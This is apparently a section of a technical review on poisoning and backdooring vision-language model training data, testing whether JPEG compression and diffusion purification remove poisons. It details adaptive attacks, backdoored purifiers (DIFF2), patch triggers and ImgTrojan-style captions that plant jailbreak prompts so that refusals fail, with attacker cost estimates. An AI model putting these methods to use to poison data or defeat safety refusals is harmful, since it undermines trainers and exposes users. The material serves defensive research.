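*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reports a similar drop for AI agents that work from online shop pages. JPEG compression at quality 60 kept accuracy at 40.0 per cent against an attacker who did not know about the defence, but at only 8.3 per cent against one who did. With added random noise as the defence, accuracy fell from 39.6 to 12.1 per cent. The attacks' perturbations were large enough for a person to perceive, so these percentages do not apply to a hidden poison, but the size of the drop agrees with the ImageNet results.

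### Preparing for some transformations and facing others

Miao and colleagues designed the album protection DP²-VL to withstand blur, cropping and similar distortions, but not JPEG compression or diffusion denoising. It still partly survived both.

One explanation is that preparing for one distortion also protects against others with a similar effect. Blur and JPEG both remove fine patterns, so a search for patterns that survive blur should favour coarse ones, which JPEG also keeps. The results fit this only loosely. In the identity scenario with brief prompts, cropping raised the ASR to 18.89 per cent, slightly more than JPEG at Q=75 did, even though the owner had prepared for cropping. Strong blur raised it further, though memorized answers may explain that.

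The perturbations might also have survived without the random distortions used in making them, as most of the plain Shadowcast poisons did. Testing DP²-VL perturbations made without those distortions would show whether the distortions helped. Either way, an owner who added JPEG compression and diffusion denoising to the optimization would probably keep more of the protection. Miao and colleagues leave resistance to purification for future work.

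### How the claims for diffusion fell

A diffusion purifier is harder to attack because the attacker must compute gradients through dozens of runs of a large neural network. The usual calculation stores every intermediate result, which for a long purification takes more memory than a graphics card normally has. Early evaluations therefore approximated the gradients, and the claimed robustness fell as the approximations improved.

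Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which reconstructs the gradients with a numerical equation solver. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim argue that the result depends on how well the solver performs. They replaced the purifier with a shortened one that removes the same total noise in fewer steps, and calculated the gradients directly through it. *ADBM* (2024) calculates them through the whole purification process.

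Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, also compute exact gradients. They save the image after each purification step, then work backwards, recomputing one step at a time. This takes more computation, but GPU memory use no longer grows with the number of steps. The table gives a defended CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on attacked images at ε=8.

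| Evaluation | Purifier | Slopes | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | DiffPure | Adjoint method | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | DiffPure | Shortened purifier | 46.84% |
| *ADBM* | DiffPure | Exact | 45.83% |
| Du and colleagues | DiffPure's type of diffusion model | Exact | 42.75% |
| Du and colleagues | Standard step-by-step diffusion model | Exact | 35.29% |
| Du and colleagues | Energy-based model | Exact | 6.08% |

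Most of the drop in DiffPure's robust accuracy had happened by 2023, and attacks using exact gradients have since lowered it by only a few more points. The energy-based purifier did far worse than DiffPure. PureGen's energy-based and diffusion versions did about equally well against attackers who had not planned for them, but results from Du and colleagues suggest that the two may not perform equally against an adaptive attack.

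Guided purification also did worse than DiffPure. Using the shortened purifier, Lee and Kim reduced the accuracy of GDMP, a guided method, from a claimed 75.59 per cent under BPDA to 24.06 per cent. This fits the earlier concern that guidance can bring back part of the perturbation, though GDMP and DiffPure differ in other ways.

Because the noise is random, the same attacked image may fool the classifier after one purification and not after the next, so counting a single error as a success exaggerates the attack's strength. Du and colleagues purified each image 50 times and judged the average. By this measure, an earlier attack, DiffAttack, left accuracy at 61.57 per cent on DiffPure's type of model, while the exact method left it at 42.75 per cent.

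An attacker who knows the random noise used in denoising can do much more damage. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites an evaluation in which accuracy fell to 16.8 per cent once the attacker controlled for the randomness. Much of the remaining robustness therefore depends on noise the attacker cannot predict. The trainer draws this noise after the poisoner has released the images, so the 16.8 per cent result should not apply to training unless the draw is predictable.

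### Coarse changes that look natural

Attacks have done even better when they exploit what the diffusion model has learned to keep. *TARO* (2026), which proposes its own purifier, tests several defences against DiffBreak, an attack by Kassis and colleagues that uses only low-frequency changes. DiffBreak keeps the image perceptually similar to the original but sets no fixed limit on each pixel value. On CIFAR-10, it reduced accuracy to 0.0 per cent for both a version of DiffPure and one-step denoising. The ECLIPSE experiments had shown the same weakness against coarse patterns.

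DiffBreak's changes may exceed the budget of 8 levels used in most poisoning studies, so the 0.0 per cent is not directly comparable with the table. Such changes could still threaten a trainer, because the budget is a researchers' convention for "too small to notice", and a poisoner only has to get past the people who review the data. A smooth change in lighting of 15 levels may attract less attention than speckles of 8 levels.

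*TARO*'s own purifier remained substantially more robust than DiffPure in this test. However, the comparison used 64 images because the attack takes so much computing, and new purifiers have often looked strong until someone designed an attack for them. Räber and colleagues make the same criticism of Lee and Kim's improved purifier, because Lee and Kim tested it only with the attack that had broken its predecessors.

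### Realistic reconstructions

Räber and colleagues attribute some of diffusion's resistance to the realism of its output. They compared neural compression models, which compress an image and rebuild it with a trained network. Some are trained only to stay close to the original pixels, and their output is blurry. Others are also trained to make the output look like a real photo, so they generate plausible texture where compression removed the original.

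One such model, CRDR, has an adjustable level of realism. The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet photos with the longest search Räber and colleagues ran.

| Reconstruction | Ordinary photos | Attacked, ε=4 | Attacked, ε=8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRDR, low realism | 46.14% | 7.68% | 1.52% |
| CRDR, high realism | 62.02% | 19.22% | 6.46% |
| JPEG | 71.02% | 0.26% | 0.02% |

The realistic version also classified more ordinary photos correctly, which accounts for part of its lead. At ε=4, it kept 31 per cent of its ordinary accuracy, while the blurry version kept 17 per cent. Realism still helped, but its advantage is smaller than in the raw figures.

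Räber and colleagues give two reasons for the benefit. A realistic reconstruction contains fewer artefacts that cause misclassification, and the invented texture can hide what remains of the perturbation. They found no sign that realism made the classifier's error surface more irregular, which would have suggested gradient masking. But some of the apparent protection came from stopping the attack early, since a search 40 times as long reduced the realistic version's accuracy at ε=8 from 24.36 to 6.46 per cent.

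Another compression model in the study, Hyperprior, shows that high accuracy under attack can be misleading. With Hyperprior in front of it, the classifier kept 78.72 per cent accuracy at ε=8 when the attacker used Hyperprior's own gradients, almost the same as without an attack. Replacing those gradients with random numbers gave nearly the same result, so they had carried no useful information. When the attacker instead used a network trained to imitate Hyperprior, accuracy fell to 0.02 per cent.

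The same imitation method failed against diffusion. Räber and colleagues spent about 2,000 GPU hours on such an attack against Lee and Kim's purifier, but accuracy at ε=8 was 69 per cent with the attack and 68 per cent without it. They suspect that the network could not learn to imitate a purifier whose output varies so much between runs.

They then attacked a weaker, nine-step version of the purifier, which let them compute gradients through the whole process. On 64 photos that the classifier had labelled correctly, the attack reduced average accuracy to 28.1 per cent. Counting photos that the defended classifier gets wrong without an attack, accuracy would be about 20 per cent. The attack took two days on two A100 GPUs, or one GPU-day for every 16 images.

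### Would these attacks work on training data?

A rate of 16 images a day on one A100 is a serious obstacle to evaluating a defence on thousands of images. But a poisoner may need only 50 images, which would take about three days.

The true total would probably be higher. Xu and colleagues used 20 times as many updates per poison as Räber and colleagues used per attacked image, which would raise the total to about 63 card-days. A purifier with 100 steps instead of nine might raise it to about 700. Most hobbyists could not run that much computation, but a well-funded group could by using 100 cards for a week. The shortened purifier that Lee and Kim used would reduce the computation, and in their test it produced an attack nearly as strong as one computed with exact gradients. These estimates assume that a poison is as easy to optimize as a test-time attack, so they may be too low.

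The attacker has advantages besides time. Many trainers start from public models and may follow a published cleaning procedure, so an attacker can test the poisons in advance by cleaning them, fine-tuning a private copy of the model and checking whether the false association appears. Random noise is also less of an obstacle when an attack uses many images. If purification ruins half the poisons, the other half may still be enough, and the attacker can release more.

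Freezing the vision encoder makes poisoning more like a test-time attack. If a feature-collision poison keeps the attacker's features after JPEG compression or denoising, the language model receives those features throughout training. Most of the new difficulty is then in surviving the cleaning, which a test-time attack must also do.

The attacks by Räber and colleagues succeed if the model assigns any wrong label, but a feature-collision poison has the harder task of matching the features of one particular subject even after cleaning. Accuracy under an untargeted attack like theirs therefore tends to understate how well a purifier would protect against feature collision.

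The poisoner also has to finalize the images before the trainer processes them. In the strongest test-time evaluations, the attacker knows the purification method and its settings and keeps adjusting the image until the attack works. A poisoner cannot query the trainer's private process or revise images already in the dataset. If the trainer has changed the quality factor, resized the images before compression or chosen a different diffusion model, the poison was optimized for a different process. The poisoner can average over many possible processes during optimization, but that leaves less of the perturbation budget for each.

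The attacker may also not know which VLM will be fine-tuned. Xu and colleagues made poisons with InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2 and tested those poisons on a different VLM, LLaVA-1.5. The attacks generally still worked but were less effective, and for the junk-food task, adding more poisons made with MiniGPT-v2 did not consistently raise the ASR. An attacker who has to guess both the encoder and the cleaner could lose effectiveness from each wrong guess. Miao and colleagues avoided this problem when protecting photos from Qwen-VL and MiniGPT-v2 by making a separate set of perturbations for each model.

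Training can also undo a feature-collision poison if the trainer updates the encoder. Gradient alignment accounts for these updates, but the attacker would have to backpropagate through the purifier as well as the whole VLM.

These differences make it harder for a poisoner to overcome diffusion than JPEG. Against JPEG, the poisoner has tools that need little computing and work even when they are inaccurate, and Xu and colleagues have shown a gain in VLM fine-tuning, so a trainer should expect a competent poisoner to prepare for it. Against diffusion, the test-time results prove that suitable perturbations exist for classifiers, but a poisoner needs a more specific effect, far more computing and a good guess about the purifier.

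A trainer can make the settings harder for an attacker to guess by keeping them private and varying them between images. This helps only if every setting removes enough of the perturbation, because images processed with milder settings may still carry enough poison for the attack to succeed. Secrecy is also weak protection for a defence that a company uses repeatedly, since the method can leak through employees, contractors or published papers.

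### A purifier that protects the attacker's pattern

An attacker may also tamper with the purifier. Training a diffusion model is expensive, so most people download one. In *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2024) built purifiers that clean ordinary perturbations but preserve one pattern the attacker chose.

Their method, DIFF2, starts with a pattern r, the trigger, which misleads a classifier when someone blends it faintly into a picture:

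x_r = (1 − α)x + αr,

where α sets the strength of the blend. The attacker then continues to train a normal diffusion model on two kinds of image. For clean images x, it learns to estimate the added noise as usual. For images x_r, it learns to estimate the noise while treating the trigger as part of the picture. After training, the purifier removes the noise from a triggered image and leaves the trigger in place.

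On CIFAR-10, the classifier mislabelled 11.6 per cent of triggered images with a clean purifier and 81.7 per cent with the tampered one. Ordinary tests would hardly have revealed the difference. Accuracy on clean images was 89.0 per cent with the tampered purifier and 89.2 per cent with the untampered one, and accuracy against standard attacks without the trigger fell by about two points. Raising the noise level from step 25 to step 125 left the attack success rate near 78 per cent.

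Li and colleagues also describe a version in which the attacker does not have to distribute the purifier. The victim downloads an uncompromised diffusion model and fine-tunes it on data that includes some triggered images. When a purifier learns from the dataset it is supposed to clean, as PureGen does, a poisoner who contributes to that dataset can try to influence both the purifier and the model later trained on the purifier's output.

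These experiments concern test-time attacks on classifiers. The DIFF2 trigger is a single pattern used on every image, whereas feature collision normally makes a different perturbation for each photo. To poison training data this way, an attacker would have to find one pattern that moves many photos towards the same features, or teach the purifier to preserve a family of patterns. The trigger also transferred poorly to a vision transformer when the attacker had designed it with a different kind of network, causing errors on 35.4 per cent of images and producing the attacker's chosen label on only 10.4 per cent. An attacker who knew the VLM's encoder could design the trigger for it directly, which might remove this weakness.

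A trainer can reduce the risk of a backdoor in the diffusion model by downloading the model from its original developer and checking that the file matches the published one. Fine-tuning the model only on images from a trusted source prevents attackers from planting a backdoor through the fine-tuning data. JPEG compression avoids both risks because it rounds values using a fixed table and has no trained weights in which to hide a trigger.

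## Poisons that do not depend on small pixel changes

JPEG compression and diffusion denoising can weaken a poison only if it depends on image detail that they change. Some poisons depend on something else, such as a visible mark, the content of a generated picture, or the text paired with an ordinary photo.

### A patch that anyone can see

In the simplest backdoor, an attacker stamps a small shape on some training images and pairs them with a chosen answer. The shape then triggers that answer when it appears on any image a user submits. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, tested such an attack on two VLMs. They put a black square on 10 per cent of the training images and changed the answers to "Backdoor Attack!". Each side of the square was a sixteenth of the image's shorter side, or 21 pixels on a 336 by 336 image. The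 attacker doesn't have to optimize the square, and so needs no access to the model.

JPEG barely changes the square. In a block entirely inside it, every luminance value is −128 after the encoder subtracts 128, so F(0,0) is −1,024 and every other coefficient is zero. At Q=50 the step for F(0,0) is 16, which divides 1,024 exactly. Even at Q=10, where the step is 80, the block decodes to black.

Diffusion denoising can replace the square, but the added noise does little to hide it. Suppose the square is 100 grey levels darker than its surroundings. It covers 441 pixels in three colour channels, so averaging its values divides the noise by about 36. At step 100 of the linear schedule, the difference is still about 85 times the noise left in the average. At step 500, where most of the picture's contrast is gone, it is about 8 times. A denoiser may still replace a shape that was rare in its training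 data, but the noisy image contains strong evidence of it.

Patches are much easier to remove from small test images. A 3-by-3-pixel square on a CIFAR-10 image stands out from the noise at step 150 about as much as the larger square, with the same contrast, does at step 500. Good results on small images are therefore weak evidence of how well denoising removes patches from a VLM's input.

### Repeated noising and denoising

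In *DATAELIXIR*, Zhou, Lv and colleagues (2023) used diffusion to clean classifier training sets that contained visible patches and other triggers. They noised each image to step 150 and denoised it, five times in a row. They kept the last ten intermediate pictures from each cycle, which gave 50 versions of every image. A classifier already trained on the poisoned data then labelled all 50.

Diffusion should damage the trigger in a poisoned image and so remove the attacker's label, while an ordinary image should keep its label throughout. The method therefore marks an image as suspect if its label changes. It then looks for the label whose suspect images spread across many other classes, since that label is probably the attacker's target. For each of those images, it picks a cleaned version that differs strongly from the original and assigns a new label with the help of a classifier trained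 on the data cleaned so far.

With 10 per cent of the images poisoned, the attack success rate (ASR) for a stamped patch fell to 0.73 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 per cent on Tiny ImageNet. On a set of face photos, it fell from 99.84 to 0.82 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images averaged 93.35 per cent across the attacks tested, slightly higher than without the defence. New classifiers trained on the cleaned CIFAR-10 data had an average ASR of 1.13 per cent.

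Zhou and colleagues replaced parts of their method with simpler rules and found that their way of choosing the cleaned picture had lowered the ASR by 97.71 percentage points, and their way of choosing the label by 62.90. Running the images through a diffusion model alone would therefore have been a much weaker defence.

The relabelling step is also hard to copy for a VLM, because its training answer may be a paragraph, whereas a classifier has a fixed list of labels to vote on. If the trainer removes the black square but leaves "Backdoor Attack!" as the answer, the model learns to produce the phrase for some ordinary pictures instead of connecting it with the square. The trainer would have to write a new answer or drop the example.

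The choice of diffusion model mattered less than one might expect, unless the model's training data contained the attack's patch. A model trained only on celebrity faces still reduced the patch attack's ASR on CIFAR-10 to 1.36 per cent, although accuracy fell to 89.53 per cent. When the training data contained the patch, the ASR was 99.76 per cent, because the model had learned the patch as a normal part of pictures and restored it. PureGen shares this risk.

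### A test-time purifier on two VLMs

Rong and colleagues compared their own defence with ZIP on LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL2.5-8B, both fine-tuned with LoRA. ZIP cleans each test image in two stages, denoising and verification. It leaves the backdoor in the weights, so its results measure only how often it stops the square from triggering the backdoor.

Each cell below gives the ASR, then the score on ordinary images. The score is accuracy, except on Flickr30k, where it is CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches human-written ones. BYE (Believe Your Eyes) is the defence Rong and colleagues propose.

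| Model and dataset | No defence | ZIP | BYE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, ScienceQA (school science) | 97.32%; 91.72 | 66.48%; 79.97 | 0.05%; 89.64 |
| LLaVA, IconQA (diagrams) | 87.85%; 80.51 | 67.97%; 77.60 | 0.00%; 83.39 |
| LLaVA, Flickr30k (photo captions) | 82.80%; 71.03 | 6.60%; 36.88 | 1.40%; 70.62 |
| LLaVA, RSVQA (satellite images) | 99.90%; 72.01 | 5.78%; 62.57 | 0.00%; 72.81 |
| InternVL, ScienceQA | 97.12%; 91.47 | 73.47%; 70.50 | 8.97%; 92.07 |
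| InternVL, IconQA | 92.13%; 89.96 | 75.77%; 86.89 | 6.87%; 89.98 |
| InternVL, Flickr30k | 76.60%; 48.55 | 34.00%; 29.62 | 12.40%; 47.17 |
| InternVL, RSVQA | 99.76%; 65.21 | 10.31%; 54.44 | 7.18%; 66.09 |

ZIP worked well on satellite images and fairly well on photos, but left the attack mostly effective on diagrams and science questions. One plausible reason is that a small black square looks more normal in a diagram than in a photo, so a denoiser is less likely to repaint it. ZIP also reduced the quality of ordinary answers in every row, and nearly halved the score on LLaVA's photo captions. Since Rong and colleagues tested ZIP for comparison with their own method, better settings might have improved these figures.

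BYE finds the poisoned examples and removes them. The trainer first fine-tunes the model on the suspect data, then measures how its attention spreads over each training image as it begins to answer. If a_t is the share of attention on image token t, the spread is the entropy

H = −Σ a_t log a_t.

LLaVA uses 576 tokens per image, so even attention would give an entropy H of about 6.4. A patch concentrates attention on itself, which lowers H. The method sorts the images into low-entropy and high-entropy groups, discards the low-entropy group and fine-tunes the model again on the rest.

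For LLaVA on Flickr30k, the ASR was only 1.4 per cent even though the filter caught just 80.3 per cent of the poisons, leaving about 197 of 1,000 in the data. The model may have attended little to the square in the missed images and so learned little from it. A training-time purifier might also succeed without erasing every patch, but ZIP's results on diagrams suggest that it could leave far too many.

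### Generated pictures that carry a trigger

Generated pictures can make a clean-label attack harder to spot because they lack the faint speckle that optimized perturbations leave in smooth areas. *CBV* describes such an attack. In its main example, a VLM outputs "dog" for a triggered image of a person. The trigger is a universal perturbation, a single faint pattern that works on any image. To plant the backdoor, the attacker needs training pictures that appear to a person to match their captions but have features like those of a triggered image.

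The attacker makes them with a diffusion model. The process starts from a noised version of a clean photo and changes each denoising step to

s′ = s + λ_I ∇S_I + λ_T ∇S_T.

Here, s is the direction in which the diffusion model would normally move the picture. S_I measures the similarity between CLIP's features for the picture being generated and for the triggered image, and S_T measures the similarity between the picture's features and those of the triggered image's caption. The weights λ_I and λ_T set how strongly each similarity influences the picture. The attack changes only the regions that a separate model marks as most important and copies the rest from the original photo.

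With 5 per cent of the training data poisoned, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 83.6 and 87.7 per cent on four VLMs, in both captioning and question answering. Clean-label attacks designed for classifiers stayed below 15 per cent in the same tests. On LLaVA, poisoning 2 per cent of the data gave an ASR of about 60 per cent. Each poisoned image took 28.7 seconds to make, compared with 205.2 seconds for Shadowcast, so an attacker can produce many of them.

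The attack changes each picture substantially. The altered picture's peak signal-to-noise ratio against the original is 22.8 to 24.0 decibels, a typical error of 16 to 18 grey levels, or about twice the usual limit of 8. This error covers the whole image, including the part the attack leaves unchanged.

Such a picture would probably survive purification. Because it comes from a diffusion model, it should already look natural, so a denoiser should change it little. The attack worked about equally well with three versions of Stable Diffusion, so it doesn't depend on one generator's quirks. It also worked on all four VLMs although the attacker used only CLIP for guidance, which suggests that the poison isn't just a fragile pattern fitted to one encoder.

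None of this has been measured. *CBV* tested fine-pruning, which removes neurons from the finished model, and three methods for detecting backdoors. All four failed or caught only a minority of cases, but none re-encodes or denoises the training images, so the results don't show how well the poisons would survive JPEG or DiffPure.

*NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) explains that steering a diffusion model with an ordinary classifier's gradient often produces a normal picture plus a small hidden perturbation, because that is the easiest way to change the classifier's output. CBV steers with CLIP's gradients in much the same way. Much of its poisoning effect could therefore come from fine patterns that a purifier can erase, while the visible changes are a by-product of regenerating the picture.

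A direct test would purify the whole training set at several noise levels before fine-tuning. Another option is to purify users' images at test time. The trigger in those images is still a faint pattern, so this might disable it even if the poison survives purification of the training images.

### Large changes at test time

Collins and colleagues wanted to generate pictures that fool classifiers through visible content, as some ordinary photos do. A classifier that has learned to associate sharks with the sea may fail on a photo of a shark lying on sand. Their method steers the generator towards a prompt that names both the true class and the wrong one, so a picture of a tiger may take on features of toilet paper. It also averages the classifier's output over several transformed copies of the picture, which weakens any pattern that depends on exact pixels.

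The table shows how often three ImageNet classifiers mislabelled the resulting images. The attacker had access only to the ordinary ResNet-50. Adversarial training means training a classifier on perturbed images so that it learns to resist them. PGD is projected gradient descent with a small perturbation budget.

| Pictures | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet | ViT-H, a large vision transformer |
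|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photos | 5.3% | 3.0% | 10.9% |
| PGD | 99.4% | 4.9% | 10.5% |
| NatADiff, random wrong class | 96.9% | 55.3% | 36.8% |
| NatADiff, similar wrong class | 99.3% | 65.3% | 45.3% |

The small perturbation hardly affected the other two classifiers, but the generated pictures often fooled them. Adversarial training against small changes gave little protection against large, natural-looking ones. Diffusion purification was also designed to remove small perturbations, so it may have the same gap. Low-frequency attacks have defeated DiffPure on CIFAR-10, which also suggests this. However, the classifier figures measure only whether attacks transfer from one classifier to another, not whether they survive a purifier.

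The comparison with poisoning is also inexact because any wrong label counts as a success here, and because a reviewer might notice a training picture that visibly mixes two subjects.

### An ordinary photo with a harmful text

Image cleaning cannot remove a poison when the attacker changes only the caption. In *ImgTrojan*, Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2024) replaced the captions of a few training images with a jailbreak prompt, a text that gets a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. The model learns to output this prompt when asked to describe those photos. The attacker later uploads one of the photos, asks for a description and then makes a harmful request, which the model processes with the jailbreak prompt already in the conversation as its own reply.

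LLaVA-1.5-7B was fine-tuned on 9,198 images. The attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model answers as judged by ChatGPT, was 8.8 per cent after training on clean data. With one jailbreak prompt, it rose to 60.0 per cent after a single poisoned image and 83.5 per cent after 92. With a second prompt, it was 0.0 per cent after one poisoned image and 28.1 per cent after 92.

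The exact size of the effect is uncertain because it varies with the judge. For the 92 images, the ASR was 83.5 per cent when judged by ChatGPT but 44.6 per cent when judged by Llama Guard, an open model for judging safety. For the single image, Llama Guard's figure was 80.0 per cent. With either judge, one image was enough to make the model's refusals fail often.

Tao and colleagues did not clean the images, but cleaning would probably not stop the attack, because the photo itself is the trigger. If JPEG compression or diffusion denoising preserves the photo well enough for useful training, its features stay close to those of the original, and the model can still connect them with the text. To break that connection, the trainer would have to distort the photo so badly that the model no longer recognised the original.

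Checking text against images is more promising, because the text plainly doesn't match the photo. Tao and colleagues report that 78.07 per cent of the poisoned pairs would pass a common filter that requires a CLIP similarity of at least 0.3, but they got that figure by putting the photo's true caption after the jailbreak prompt. In that form, the stronger prompt had an attack success rate of only 17.1 per cent. The rate was 48.6 per cent when the true caption came before the prompt, so an attacker can hide some of the mismatch and keep part of the effect.

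Further training on clean data does not reliably remove the poison's effect either. After training on 10,000 clean instruction examples, the stronger prompt's ASR fell from 83.5 to 20.3 per cent, but the weaker prompt's rose from 28.1 to 39.6 per cent.

### What remains for other checks

A trainer who only cleans images does not check whether the answers are true, harmful or out of place. The jailbreak captions remain fully effective, and false answers stay in the data even when diffusion has erased their accompanying patch. A person or a language model reading the text could catch many of these examples, including every one that contains a plain "Backdoor Attack!".

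For visible patches, it makes sense to filter the original images with BYE first and then purify those that remain. BYE relies on the patch drawing the model's attention, so a purifier that partly repaints the patch could keep BYE from detecting it while leaving the wrong answer in place.

Generated clean-label images are harder to defend against because their text is correct and they have no obvious patch. Until someone tests purification on them, trainers have more reason to check where images came from and limit how many each contributor can supply than to rely on JPEG compression or diffusion denoising.

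## Loss of small text and other fine detail

Cleaning does the most damage to image content that is as fine as a perturbation, and printed text is the clearest example. A few pixels can distinguish a 3 from an 8 in a price, and the answer paired with the image may quote that price. JPEG mostly makes such detail fainter, while diffusion can replace it with something else. In tests on VLMs, diffusion has reduced reading accuracy far more than JPEG has.

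### A receipt with letters 8 pixels high

LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder takes images of 336 by 336 pixels. At that size, a receipt with 30 lines has about 11 pixels per line, so its letters are about 8 pixels high and their strokes about one pixel wide. A refund on this receipt might start with a minus sign 4 pixels long and 1 pixel high, centred in an otherwise blank JPEG block. If compression or denoising removed the sign, the refund would look like a charge.

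Sharp edges on such a thin stroke require high-frequency patterns, which JPEG quantizes with the largest steps. The damage depends on how dark the print is, so the table shows results for faded print, 40 grey levels darker than the paper, and fresh print, 200 levels darker.

| Treatment | Faded minus sign | Fresh minus sign |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, Q=75 | 36 to 42 levels of contrast left | Hardly changed |
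| JPEG, Q=50 | 22 to 34 levels left | Hardly changed |
| Noise at t=100, before denoising | 3.2 times the noise | 16 times the noise |

The values for faded print are ranges because the rounding depends on which row of the block the sign falls in. Q=50 can remove nearly half of the faded sign's contrast, but in the same row it leaves the fresh sign with about 195 of its 200 levels. JPEG also adds faint ripples around the sign, as it does around any sharp edge.

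Fresh print survives compression and denoising because its contrast with the page is 25 times as large as a perturbation of 8 levels. Faded print loses more detail because its contrast is only five times as large as that perturbation.

The sign covers four pixels in three colour channels, and averaging those 12 values reduces the noise at t=100 from about 43 levels to about 12.5. Someone who knew exactly where to look would misjudge whether the sign was there about 5 per cent of the time with faded print and almost never with fresh print. The same figures apply to any other four-pixel detail, such as the strokes that close the left side of a 3 to make an 8.

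The noise alone does not make fresh print unreadable. Whether the print stays readable depends on the denoiser, which may have been trained on photos of animals and household objects, with few receipts. It can learn that small dark marks belong on the paper without learning which marks form a particular digit.

### Missing detail and wrong detail

Suppose a noisy digit is 70 per cent likely to be an 8 and 30 per cent likely to be a 3. Single-pass denoising averages the two, so the strokes that only the 8 has come out at 70 per cent of their full darkness. Step-by-step denoising produces one digit or the other, so even an ideal model would produce a crisp 8 in 70 per cent of runs and a crisp 3 in the rest.

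Single-pass diffusion denoising can blur a digit and lose detail, as JPEG does with faded print. Step-by-step denoising can replace the digit with a different one. This error is harder to catch, because a reviewer can see that a digit is blurred but can't tell from a sharp 3 that the original was an 8.

JPEG compression and diffusion denoising both cause trouble in training because they change the image but not the answer. If the answer gives a total of 18.60 but the total is a smudge in the cleaned image, the training loss still rewards the model for stating 18.60. The model therefore learns to guess exact amounts that it cannot read, though mainly on unclear images. It can still learn from other examples that a clear 8 means 8.

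If the purifier changes 18.60 to a clear 13.60 on a receipt and the label is still 18.60, the model learns to write "8" for an image of a 3. Suppose 3s and 8s are equally common and the purifier swaps 5 per cent of each. A model that fits the training data as well as possible will then give "8" a 5 per cent probability whenever the image shows a clear 3. This probability is wrong for the user's receipt, which has not been through the purifier. If every digit had the same error rate and the model sampled its answers from these probabilities, about 19 per cent of four-digit amounts would contain a mistake.

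A model that always picks the most probable digit would avoid most of these mistakes. But training would still have made it rely less on the image, so the patterns it learned about usual prices could more easily override what the receipt shows. In effect, the trainer has mislabelled some of the clean data. Unlike errors chosen by a poisoner, these are random, but they can affect every text-heavy image in the dataset.

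Redrawn faces pose the same problem, as in the photo album that Miao and colleagues cleaned.

### How much reading accuracy VLMs lose

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, measured the loss on clean images. Their purifier, DiffCAP, adds noise in small steps until the cosine similarity between the vision encoder's features before and after a step reaches 0.96, then starts denoising. It usually stops adding noise well before DiffPure, which they ran at a fixed noise level of t=0.075, or about step 75 of 1,000. At that setting, DiffPure adds noise of about 33 grey levels, less than in the receipt example.

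The test used LLaVA-1.5-7B on 500 images each from TextVQA, which asks about text in photos, and VQAv2, which asks general questions. The attacked images carry perturbations of ε=4, made without taking the defence into account. JPEG-DL is a JPEG layer with trainable settings, so its results do not correspond to a particular quality factor.

| Cleaning at test time | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, attacked | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, attacked |
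|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 0.0% | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| JPEG-DL | 34.6% | 21.1% | 68.8% | 45.8% |
| DiffCAP | 28.3% | 28.9% | 70.3% | 68.5% |
| DiffPure | 20.9% | 22.2% | 67.3% | 66.0% |

When DiffPure was applied to clean images, the model lost 44 per cent of its accuracy on questions about text in the images but only 10 per cent on general questions. A second model, OpenFlamingo-9B, fell from 23.8 to 13.6 per cent on TextVQA but only from 48.5 to 45.1 per cent on VQAv2.

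The scores on clean images provide the control missing from the photo-album study by Miao and colleagues. With DiffPure, LLaVA did about as well on attacked text images as on clean ones, so almost all of the shortfall came from lost content, and gentler cleaning would have improved the result. JPEG-DL lowered the score on clean text images by 2.5 points, and the attack lowered it by another 13.5. Most of that shortfall came from the perturbation, so stronger cleaning would have helped.

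DiffCAP noises images more gently than DiffPure and beat it in every column, but the model still lost almost a quarter of its text accuracy on clean images. For stronger attacks, Fu and colleagues set a minimum noise level of t=0.04, about 18 grey levels, and LLaVA's TextVQA score on clean images fell from 36.9 to 25.1 per cent. The test used only 100 images per dataset, so the figure is rough, but it suggests that even light noising can remove a good deal of text.

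The clean columns matter most when poisoned images are rare in the training set, because nearly all the images contain no poison to remove.

Large characters survive cleaning much better. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that fill most of the picture, CLIP classified 75.2 per cent of clean images correctly. It classified 79.6 per cent correctly when the images had been attacked and then cleaned with DiffCAP. Character size at the time of cleaning therefore matters more than whether an image contains text.

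### Compression that keeps the scene and changes the words

Research on image compression shows the same split. In *Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested nine VLMs on more than a million images compressed with 11 methods, each at four levels. Some methods, such as JPEG, follow fixed rules, some use networks trained for accurate reconstruction, and others use generative models to fill in missing detail.

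The next table shows the average change in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores relative to uncompressed images across the tested range of file sizes. OCRBench tests text reading and has a maximum score of 1,000. GQA contains general questions about scenes, and SEEDBench tests a mix of visual skills.

| Compression method | OCRBench | GQA | SEEDBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | −334.6 | −13.28 | −18.00 |
| MLIC, trained for accurate reconstruction | −83.8 | −5.06 | −3.83 |
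| RDEIC, diffusion | −399.6 | −3.21 | −2.17 |
| StableCodec, diffusion | −662.1 | −4.77 | −4.49 |

Both diffusion methods did much better than JPEG on general questions but worse on text. StableCodec lost about twice as many OCRBench points as JPEG. The diffusion methods can produce smaller files, so the table does not compare them with JPEG at equal size. But smaller files cannot explain why they did worse only on text, since they would lower the scores on general questions too. A better explanation is that the generative decoder produces a convincing scene but gets the words in it wrong.

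The large JPEG losses were measured over settings that include very heavy compression, so they do not show how much would be lost at Q=75 or Q=50. Zhang and colleagues found that VLMs performed worst below 0.1 bits per pixel, or about 1.4 kilobytes for a 336 by 336 image. Larger models were not consistently more robust to compression, so a trainer cannot count on a bigger VLM to make up for lost text.

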